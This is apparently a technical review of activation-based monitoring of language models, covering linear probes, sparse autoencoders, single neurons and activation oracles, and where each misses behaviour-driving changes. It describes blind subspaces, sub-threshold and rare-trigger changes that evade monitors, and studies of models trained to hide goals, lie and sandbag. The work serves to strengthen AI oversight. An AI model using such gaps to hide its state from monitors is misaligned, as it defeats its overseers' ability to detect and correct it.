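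In a noisy system, a stealthy attack is one that is hard to distinguish statistically from normal operation, rather than one that stays below a threshold. For one class of noisy systems, *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) proves an upper bound on the error an attacker can cause, which rises with the permitted statistical difference. A perfectly stealthy attacker in that setting can cause no extra error. There is no such guarantee when probes miss a direction that affects behaviour, because the effect of a perfectly hidden change can be as large as the change allows.

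### Large changes

K describes small changes around one activation. If the output included the term x3², the direction e3 would be prediction-null at x3 = 0, yet changing x3 from 0 to 3 would raise the output by 9.

In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this approximation gets worse. They took 200 messages to an imaginary bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token with a similar one. They used the same kind of matrix, calculated at the model's input, to rank how much the first token of the reply would change between versions. For Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, their ranking's correlation with the actual one was 0.40 when they calculated the matrix at one of the two messages being compared. It rose to 0.84 when they recalculated the matrix at several points along the straight line between the two. For GPT-2, it rose from 0.40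 to 0.91.

In the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down", replacing "you" with "Vous" made Qwen3 answer in French, the largest effect of all 50 replacements. The matrix at the original message ranked this replacement only 26th, while the calculation along the line ranked it second. A developer who looks for dangerous directions with K at a single activation could similarly rank a direction with a large effect too low.

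Recalculating K along the way corrects many of these errors, but it requires a particular change to test, so it can't search thousands of dimensions for an unknown one. More encouragingly, Wang and colleagues found that in a small artificial model, the direction they calculated from K remained almost exactly right at step sizes far beyond those at which the theory guarantees an accurate KL estimate. This may not hold for transformers.

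### Later tokens and rare events

K concerns one prediction, usually the next token. That prediction depends on a single final activation, so K's rank can't exceed that activation's dimension, however long the prompt is. If the state consists of the activations at all 1,000 tokens of a prompt, at least 99.9% of its dimensions are null for the next token, but many of them still influence later tokens through attention.

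In *J-CoT*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a Jacobian that averages an activation's effect on the final layer over the current token and all later ones, and over many texts. They use it to pass information between steps of a model's reasoning, but a defender could use it to find directions with delayed effects. But opposite effects cancel in the average. A direction that strongly encourages refusal in half of the texts and discourages it just as strongly in the other half would have an average effect of zero.

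Averaging K itself avoids this, because K contains squared effects. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers equals the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over answers that the original model would write. A developer could sample many answers, calculate K at each later token with respect to the same early activation, and add the results. This method follows directly from the mathematics, but it would take far more computation than calculating K once.

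Sampling still misses effects that appear only on rare inputs. Suppose an altered model stores a marker in x4 that has no effect until a later message contains a particular phrase. Every K calculated from text without the phrase will assign e4 a value of zero, and averaging over more such text won't change that.

Rare outputs cause a related problem, because F weights each token by its probability. Suppose a harmful token has a probability of one in a million and a change raises its logit by 7. Its probability rises about 1,100-fold, to 0.11%. The quadratic formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.00002. The true value is more than 40 times as large but still only 0.001, so a search for output-sensitive directions would probably miss this direction. In a service that handles millions of conversations, a probability of 0.11% could produce thousands of harmful answers. For a known harmful behaviour,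 the developer should therefore calculate the bound with b, which doesn't shrink just because the behaviour is currently unlikely.

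## Probes that read directions the model does not use

The bounds in the previous section took the probes' directions as given. A probe's direction is trained only to separate labelled examples, so it may not be one the model uses. A probe can therefore be accurate without monitoring the direction that drives the behaviour.

### Three tests of a direction

Researchers can use a direction w of length one in three ways:

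- To *detect*, they compute w·x and check how well it separates labelled cases.
- To *steer*, they add a multiple of w to the activation and see whether the behaviour changes. This tests whether the direction is sufficient.
- To *project it out*, they replace x with x − (w·x)w, so that the activation has no component along w. If the behaviour survives, the model did not need that component. This is the necessity test.

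The results can disagree. In the four-dimensional example, let c be 1 in harmful text and 0 in harmless text. Let x2 equal c and x3 equal c + 10·x4, where x4 is a small random number unrelated to harm. With x1 at zero, the behaviour is 2·x3. The table compares three probes. For its last two columns, the starting point is harmful text with x4 = 0, where the behaviour is 2.

| Probe reads | Separates the labels | Steering by one unit changes the behaviour by | Behaviour after projecting out | Score change if x3 alone rises by 1 |
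|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | Perfectly | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x3 | Roughly | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x3 − 10·x4 | Perfectly | 0.2 | 1.98 | 1 |

The first and third probes are perfect detectors that nearly fail both causal tests, but only the first does not respond to x3. The third gives x4 a large weight to cancel the noise in x3, and it still responds to every change in x3. The causal tests measure how the probe's direction affects the model. Evaluating a monitor also requires the last column, which measures how much the probe responds when the model's behaviour changes.

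Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar split in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions ranging from the difference between the two classes' average activations to that difference corrected for the variation within each class, as in the third probe. They set the steering strength for each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

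The best detectors of truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. But the best truthfulness detector shifted the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the plain difference did. The best sentiment detector steered about as well as the plain difference, so the gap in steering depends on the concept.

### Why training finds inert directions

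Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how a probe can end up on directions that do nothing. They study probes that predict a number by least squares. Along each principal component of the activations (a set of perpendicular axes whose coordinates are uncorrelated), such a probe has the weight

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant component has some covariance with the target by chance. Suppose n is 10,000 and the target has a standard deviation of 1. An irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 1 typically gets a weight of about 0.01. If its standard deviation is 0.001, the chance covariance is a thousand times smaller but the variance is a million times smaller, so without regularization the weight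 is about 10. With λ = 100, that weight falls to about 0.001.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". To test a direction, they took its component from one person's activation, put it into another's, and checked whether the model then predicted the first person's decade. They also trained a direction on the results of these swaps, as a causal reference.

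| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the swap | Variance along it | Angle to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularized probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Regularized probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Causal reference | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The unregularized probe read the birth year most accurately, but swapping its component left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. The regularized probe read the year less accurately, but swapping its component roughly halved the error.

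This probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on prompts it had not seen, so testing on new examples would have revealed the problem. That test would have missed the problem in the other experiment, which used a small transformer that predicts sequences from a simple random process. There the unregularized probe was about ten times as accurate as the regularized one even on held-out sequences, yet steering with it had almost no effect, so a probe that generalizes well may still read a direction the model does not use.

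The remedy in this study was to choose λ by the swap results rather than by accuracy. The theory covers least-squares probes, but most safety probes use logistic regression, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison for a logistic probe. The only large model tested was Llama-2-7B.

### Properties that travel with the label

More data reduces chance covariance, but it doesn't help when the labels correlate with another property of the prompts. For example, harmful prompts in a training set may be longer or more formal than harmless ones. The difference between the class averages then contains a component for length or formality as well as one for harm.

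An independent researcher tested this explanation on directions for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families. Nearly all the directions detected their behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and steering along them changed the behaviour in every case. Projecting the directions out gave mixed results. In Gemma-2, removing the difference between class averages raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points instead of lowering it.

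The researcher then removed the direction of greatest variation within the classes, assuming it carried the unrelated property, and recalculated the difference. Projecting out the new direction lowered Gemma-2's refusal rate by 17 points. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.54 in Gemma-2 but only 0.12 in Mistral, which suggests that Mistral's original direction reflected almost entirely the unrelated property.

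The correction doesn't always help. In Llama-3, the two refusal directions had a cosine of at least 0.92, and the correction slightly weakened the effect. The researcher therefore proposed keeping the original direction when the cosine is at least 0.80 and using the corrected one otherwise. This rule found a direction whose removal reduced the behaviour in 17 of 22 combinations of model, behaviour and training checkpoint. The researcher chose the threshold using the same 22 combinations, so we don't know how well it would work on new behaviours.

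The four-dimensional example shows why the explanation is plausible and where it is incomplete. Suppose x2 measures formality, and harmful requests exceed harmless ones by an average of 3 in x2 and 1 in x3. The difference between the averages is (0, 3, 1, 0). Steering along it still changes the behaviour, because it includes some x3. Projecting it out of an informal harmful request, (0, 0, 1, 0), leaves (0, −0.3, 0.9, 0), so the behaviour falls only from 2 to 1.8. But projecting it out of a typical harmful request, (0, 3, 1, 0), leaves the zero vector, so the behaviour disappears. The confound can therefore preserve the behaviour only in requests where harm and formality do not occur together in the usual way.

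### Splitting a probe into features

A model may use only part of a probe's direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUROC of 0.98. They decomposed the probe using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a list of 16,384. They instructed the model to answer wrongly when judging factual statements.

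They ranked the features in two ways, by alignment with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 22 of the top 200 features appeared in both lists, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Most of the features the probe weighted most heavily were therefore not among those the answer depended on most.

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The order was the same on held-out statements, though the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The next table gives averages over five repetitions, each with 16 features removed.

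| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Most sensitive for the answer | 5.4% | 6% |
| Chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 40% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The first two rows are the most worrying for a monitor. The features on both lists had twice the effect on the answers but a third of the effect on the probe's reading, so a change made through them could alter the model's behaviour while barely changing the reading.

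For the fourth row, Tiwari and colleagues chose features using a learned rule based on both how strongly each feature fires and how closely it aligns with the probe. These features had large effects on both the answers and the probe's reading, so the probe was picking up at least some of what the model uses. Projecting out the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so this probe passes the necessity test. However, inspecting its weights was not a reliable way to find out which features matter.

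Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest either. In a sample of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

### When removing a direction changes nothing

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied small networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly refining two internal states, without writing out their reasoning. Linear probes on these states predicted whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule with about 88% accuracy, and whether a maze path was valid with up to 96% accuracy. But projecting out the probe directions had about as little effect as projecting out random ones.

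The states themselves mattered, since removing one whole state at every step lowered Sudoku accuracy by about 19 points. Rodrigues and Kang also found that removing the 50 most active sparse features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for 50 random ones. They conclude that the computation is spread across the state.

In language models, the results vary with the direction. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for the direction along which a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, then projected it out at every layer in three models. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the direction had an AUROC of 0.778, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned for wrong ones fell from 17.8% to 13.0%. Removing the direction had no detectable effect in the other two models, where the AUROCs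 were 0.632 and 0.710, although both directions separated the cases significantly better than chance.

Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that a probe's accuracy predicts whether the model uses the direction the probe reads. They base this on three models, which is thin evidence. Emneby and colleagues also found accurate probes for directions the model does not use, which counts against the claim as a general rule.

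A failed ablation is also hard to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that removing one direction usually doesn't remove the information. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no fact y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Projecting out the first coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the fact from the second copy. If the model also uses the second copy, its behaviour won't change, even though it needs the fact.

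Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed one probe direction, a refitted probe nearly always matched the original probe's accuracy. On two of the three tasks, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy when a single direction was removed. Jiang then removed directions one after another until no linear probe worked or 100 were gone. This reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by no more than 3.9%.

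Rodrigues and Kang's result therefore shows only that their networks can do without those particular directions. The networks may still use information about Sudoku rule violations. The effect of a projection also depends on which direction it removes. In the example of the two copies, the class averages differ by (1, 1), and projecting out that difference removes both copies. Projecting out the difference between class averages always makes the averages equal, so no linear probe can then give the two classes different average scores on the same data.

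Later layers can also rebuild what an ablation removes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deals with this by taking a direction found at layer 40 and projecting it out at all 80 layers of the model. Derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other, while projecting out a random direction had no such effect. An ablation at one layer could have missed the effect. Later layers might also have rebuilt the ablated direction in some of the five cases where the four-family experiments found no causal direction, as that researcher acknowledges.

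Both objections weaken the claim that the model doesn't use the information, but they still leave a problem for the monitor. If the behaviour survives the ablation because the model reads a second copy of the information, that copy lies along a direction the probe doesn't measure. If later layers rebuild the missing component, they must use other information in the same activation or at other tokens. When ablating a single direction changes nothing, the behaviour has some other source, whether or not the model uses the concept. Even an ablation that changes the behaviour doesn't rule out other sources.

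### Reading the situation or the text

Sometimes the property that correlates with the label is the prompt itself. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether probes can predict a harmful action before the model takes it. Features from Llama-3.1-8B identified the prompt's domain with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When they trained probes on one domain and tested them on another, the probes gave no improvement in five of six pairings.

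Fomin and colleagues found a direction in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original. But a monitor reading this direction raised no alarm in any of 342 cases where the model then continued an unsafe passage. The direction identified which model was running but did not predict whether that model would continue an unsafe passage.

Text can also give away the answer more directly. A system prompt may instruct the model to underperform, or the model may mention its plan while reasoning. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that filtering out such passages lowered probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. It also reports results for models trained to misbehave without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC for biased answers was 0.58, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text. For deliberate underperformance, it was 0.51, barely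 better than guessing, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text.

A simple check is to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the text alone. In the forum post *probing for calibrated rare action*, a classifier that used only the words in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.83 for the probe. Another check is to keep the suspicious wording and remove the bad intent. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, tested deception probes on sarcasm, on games that call for wrong answers, and on requests to recite or translate someone else's lie. The probes often raised false alarms.

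### When a correlated direction is good enough

A probe can be a useful alarm without reading the cause of a behaviour, just as a smoke detector is useful although smoke doesn't cause fires. A probe that reads the situation can pick out conversations that deserve a closer look. It becomes unreliable when the situation no longer correlates with the behaviour, for instance because someone has altered the weights or because the model misbehaves in a setting that looks ordinary.

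A large angle between the probe and a causal direction doesn't prove there is a problem either. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) uses the cosine between a detecting direction and a controlling direction as its central measurement. But in 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so they are within about a degree of perpendicular. The probe x3 − 10·x4 is at an angle of 84° to x3 and still registers every change in x3.

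The figures for Llama-2-7B support the same conclusion. The unregularized probe was 84.7° from the causal reference, a cosine of 0.09. A change of one standard deviation along the reference, about 2.9 units, would move the probe's reading by 0.27. That is about twice the reading's own standard deviation of about 0.14, so the change, added on its own, would be fairly conspicuous. The probe therefore responds to changes along the direction that controls the model, even though its own direction is ineffective for control. This calculation applies published figures that Emneby and colleagues did not use to study monitors. It suggests that developers should report how far a behaviour-changing push moves the monitor's reading, relative to the reading's normal variation, instead of an angle.

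The best evidence that probes can work without a causal test comes from *Telling FIBS* by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They trained several kinds of probe, including small transformers that read many layers and tokens, on up to 152,980 transcripts, some of which contained knowing falsehoods. In simulated tasks where an AI agent secretly pursued a second goal, their strongest probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

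Another test used eight fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a hidden goal that it had learned to deny. The same denial could be a lie from one version and true from another, so the text could not give away the answer. The probes distinguished lies from true denials with AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight versions, so they can detect more than wording. However, comparing the model's probabilities for admitting and denying a lie worked about as well, with a median of 91.3% against 90.8% for the transformer probe.

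The probe did worst, at 63%, on a version trained to underperform in mathematics. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the figure rose to 93%. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this version may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example, in which case the probe was right not to detect a lie. The example may instead have supplied the kind of textual evidence that earlier probes relied on.

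## Monitors built on sparse features and on models that read activations

Training a probe on labelled examples can produce a direction that separates them well but has little effect in the model. Developers can instead learn a large set of directions from unlabelled activations and then choose which ones to monitor. They usually learn these directions with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Tiwari and colleagues used to decompose a probe.

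### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder processes an activation x in three steps.

1. The *encoder* multiplies x by a matrix with m rows, where m is usually several times d, and adds constants. This gives one number per feature.
2. A *sparsity rule* sets most of these numbers to zero. The TopK rule keeps only the k largest. The JumpReLU rule keeps each number that exceeds a threshold.
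3. The *decoder* multiplies each remaining number by that feature's fixed direction and adds the results, plus a constant. The sum is x̂, an approximation of x.

The difference x − x̂ is the *reconstruction error*. Training minimizes its average squared length while the sparsity rule limits how many features are active. Researchers then label a feature by inspecting the texts that activate it. A monitor can raise an alarm when a feature labelled "malware" has a high value, or feed many features to a classifier.

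In control theory terms, which the literature on autoencoders doesn't generally use, the autoencoder is an unusual observer. An observer usually infers the state from a few readings, but the autoencoder starts with the whole activation and produces an estimate that people can interpret. A monitor that uses only the features can't use information that this estimate leaves out.

### Why a complete dictionary can still miss a change

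Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x1 and x2. One feature reads x1, the other reads x2, and each has a JumpReLU threshold of 1. Their directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), span the whole space, so two linear probes with the same weights would detect every possible change.

| Activation | Feature values | Reconstruction | Error | Behaviour x1 + 2·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.2) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0.2) | 3.4 |
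| (3, 0.9) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 4.8 |

Raising x2 by 0.7 changes the behaviour by 1.4, but x2 stays below its threshold, so both feature values stay the same. The whole change in x2 goes into the reconstruction error. In a real dictionary, the error also contains changes along directions that the available features represent badly.

TopK also has no fixed threshold, so a change in one feature can turn off another. With k = 1, the activation (2, 2.5) activates only the second feature. If x1 rises to 3, the first feature becomes active instead and the second drops from 2.5 to 0, although x2 has not changed. A monitor that reads only the second feature would then stop raising its alarm.

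If 64 of the dictionary's features are active, a sufficiently small change to the activation affects the feature values only through those 64 rows of the encoder. With d = 4,096, the small changes that leave every feature value the same therefore span at least 4,032 dimensions, however many features the dictionary has. Unlike the blind subspace of a linear probe, this subspace depends on which features are active. A larger change will often push another feature over its threshold and become visible, but this isn't guaranteed. In the two-feature example, x2 could fall to −100 without changing either feature value.

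Thresholds can also be too high for the features that matter most for safety monitoring. Some training methods keep the strongest values across a whole batch of tokens, so developers must estimate a fixed threshold for each feature before using the feature on a single conversation. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, found that the standard estimate is biased upwards because it averages the smallest value that survived in each batch, ignoring batches in which the feature never fired. The bias was worst for rare features, which probably include many of the dangerous ones. The average number of active features fell from 360 in training to 289 in use.

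Finally, a monitor misses any feature that nobody chose to include. Developers could include more features, but they need a good way to choose them. One common method removes each feature in turn and ranks the features by how much the model's predictions worsen. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations. About 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features, so the ranking had mostly picked out artefacts of a particular training run.

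### How much the reconstruction leaves out

The cause of these artefacts also makes the usual measure of reconstruction quality misleading. A few tokens, often the first in a text, have enormous values in a few dimensions. As a result, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle-layer activations that Delisle and Tan studied. An autoencoder can get an excellent score by reconstructing that direction almost perfectly, even if it reconstructs everything else much less accurately.

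In Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, the other directions together account for only 0.11% of the variance. The autoencoder failed to explain 33% of that, or 0.04% of the total, so its reported explained variance was 99.96%.

| Model | Variance explained, as usually reported | Variance unexplained outside the dominant direction | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 14% | 0.08 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.7% | 28% | 0.24 |
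| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 26% | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 33% | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.3% | 22% | 0.08 |

For the last column, Delisle and Tan replaced the model's activations with their reconstructions and ran the rest of the model. A rise of 0.08 in the loss means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 8%, and a rise of 0.24 means it falls by about 21%. The unexplained part therefore affects the model's predictions, but its size does not reliably indicate how much. Pythia and Llama have similar unexplained shares, yet the loss rises almost three times as much in Pythia.

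These dictionaries were fairly small, with four features per dimension and 64 active at a time. In GPT-2, doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained share from 14.9% to 13.1%, and doubling the number active at once lowered it to 11.3%. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut Qwen's share to 22% but lowered the others by less than a twentieth.

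Developers often monitor a middle layer, and the middle layers are especially hard to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues studied a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that predicts the output of each layer's feed-forward network using features from that layer and earlier ones. On Qwen3-8B it left 27% of the variance unexplained on average. With ten active features in every layer, the unexplained variance was 5% to 12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoder divide the same number of active features among its layers reduced the unexplained variance in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

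Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether larger dictionaries would eventually eliminate unexplained variance. They found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the rest stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. If that trend continues, a wider dictionary alone won't give a complete readout.

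Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the remainder is not just harmless noise. Earlier work reviewed by Engels and colleagues had found that reconstruction errors damage predictions more than random changes of equal length. Later researchers compared the errors with changes that point from one real activation towards another and found no such difference. The errors therefore seem to matter about as much as ordinary differences between activations.

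A monitor must also account for how the reconstruction error responds to changes. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports a test in Pythia-70M, a very small model. The experimenters changed some features, then inserted the exact feature values this produced at a later layer, but kept the old reconstruction error. The model's score for a grammatical choice was still off by an average of 0.269 logits. The exact feature values were not enough to predict the behaviour because part of the effect had passed through the error.

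A better reconstruction may not help much with this. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six autoencoders at the same place in Gemma-3 1B. Their reconstruction error was barely correlated (−0.11 to 0.03) with two measures of how badly the features' separate effects accounted for their joint effect on behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) likewise shows that success at reconstructing a network's outputs doesn't ensure success at replacing the network without changing the model's behaviour, or vice versa. Developers who use features as sensors should therefore measure the behavioural effect of reconstruction error directly.

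### Feature probes against raw probes

A dictionary that loses information could still make a better monitor if the remaining information is in a more useful form. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, by Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI, tests this on a version of GPT-4o. Their dictionary had about 512,000 features. They took each feature's highest value across each passage's tokens, kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them.

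These feature probes beat a linear probe on the last token's raw activation at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. With little training data, they did worse at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, apparently because the last token contained most of the relevant information and the other tokens added noise.

Much of the advantage comes from reading every token, though this benefit depends on having features. When Tillman and Mossing took the highest value of each raw coordinate across tokens, performance fell. A raw coordinate mixes many properties, so its maximum has no clear meaning. They did not test probes with learned attention over tokens, which other researchers had found helpful, so their comparison doesn't show that features beat the best raw probes. Two earlier comparisons, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, found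 that feature-based methods rarely did.

Tillman and Mossing got about the same results when they used the encoder's numbers before the sparsity rule set most of them to zero, so the rule did little to hurt performance in these tests. That makes sense if harmful passages usually push some relevant feature well above its threshold at some token. The result is less reassuring about a deliberate change that stays below the threshold at every token.

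In two of four tests that changed the language or format of the conversation, feature probes also generalized worse than raw probes with similar accuracy on familiar data. Another method adds a question about harassment or violence after the passage and probes the last token. It generalized at least as well as the raw probe in all four tests, but it requires extra computation by the model.

A later result suggests that cleaner dictionaries may not improve detection much. After Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, the top-ranked features became far more reproducible, but the accuracy of classifiers using 20 features changed by less than one percentage point on average across four text-classification tasks.

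### Single neurons as sensors

Reconstruction error arises because the dictionary is a separate model trained to approximate the one being monitored. A monitor could avoid this error by reading the model's own neurons, the hidden units of its feed-forward networks. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, scales a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. The contributions of all the neurons in a layer sum exactly to the feed-forward network's output.

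Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to apparently unrelated texts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that most of this confusion came from poor tools and older architectures. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as one job.

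Experiments on the neurons' outputs support a similar view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a Gospel writer, and it adds the token "John" in both cases.

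Weak activations seem to matter less than strong ones. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in the specialised subnetworks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. A monitor that ignores weak activations may therefore miss less than the number it ignores would suggest. But the loss was averaged over ordinary text, and a neuron that contributes little there could still matter for a rare harmful behaviour.

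That model may also be unusually sparse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token when all were allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A monitor may therefore have to cover more neurons in larger models, even if each one is easy to interpret.

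Neurons are currently most useful as detectors when there are no labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than trained classifiers.

Neurons also have blind spots. In recent models, each neuron multiplies two readings, one of which acts as a gate. When the gate is nearly closed, the other reading can change a lot with little effect on the neuron's output. This blind spot is less serious than the one created by an autoencoder's threshold, because the neuron also passes almost nothing on to the rest of the model. However, attention heads and other neurons can still use the same change. A monitor that reads only a few neurons also misses everything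 the others write, and Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

### Models that describe activations in words

Monitors based on features or neurons need someone to decide in advance what to look for, which seriously limits their ability to detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to decompose models completely to working on safety uses, including monitoring for misalignment that the model doesn't express in words. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models.

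An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the design Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the oracle is a copy of the monitored model with a LoRA adapter. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each token of the monitored text, and the monitored model's activation for that token is added to the oracle's residual stream at the placeholder. The prompt ends with a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle answers in ordinary language, so the same oracle can look for many different things.

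The oracle receives the whole activation vector and has no blind subspace in the strict sense used for linear probes, but it can still fail to report something it has received. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) demonstrated this in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* with versions of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to keep a word secret. Each version gave hints about one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. They also trained stricter versions that refused to help.

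One might expect an oracle to read a model better after training on that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva found the opposite. These are the results for the hint-giving models trained only on the secret-word task:

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word named | Exact word or a close associate named |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
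| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The gap depended on the word rather than the model. For a model trained to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

The missing word was still present inside the oracle. When the monitored model was giving hints, a linear probe on a late layer of the oracle identified the word about 93% of the time, compared with 94% in the oracle trained on the original model and 20% by chance. But when Bersia and Gaintseva applied the oracle's output matrix to its final layer, the correct words had median ranks between 97th and 8,788th in the vocabulary, compared with first to third in the original oracle. Switching off the adapter in layers 18 to 23 restored the correct word's probability the most.

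A likely explanation is that a concept present in every training example doesn't help the oracle distinguish one example from another, so training may teach it to ignore the concept. The experiments show where the failure occurs but don't establish this cause.

The probe's training and test data came from the same fine-tuned models, so the probe could have recognised a model by some other trace and inferred the word from that. The table provides separate evidence that the information was available, because oracles trained on other models could usually name the word. The study also covers only five words and one base model, and the gap was smaller for the stricter versions, on which all the oracles did worse.

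A developer can calculate the blind subspace of a fixed linear readout from its weights, but no comparable calculation exists for an oracle, which has to be tested on models whose hidden concepts are known. An oracle's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether it is right, because the fine-tuned oracles often remained confident while naming the wrong word. A developer who adapts an oracle to a new model should therefore keep the original oracle for comparison, along with a linear probe for any concept important enough to have labelled examples.

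## What architecture and training leave readable in a model

Architecture and training affect what a monitor can find in a model's activations, although all the monitors discussed so far take the model as given. Further training can move a signal away from the probe that reads it. The text a model writes is also evidence about its internal state, and is the easiest to collect.

### How much the text reveals

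Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025), in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, ask whether someone who sees only a language model's output can work out its state. They define the state as the window of the last c tokens. At each step the network φ computes scores from the window, a rule π converts the scores into a token, and that token enters the window as the oldest one leaves:

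(x1, x2, …, xc) → (x2, …, xc, π(φ(x1, …, xc)))
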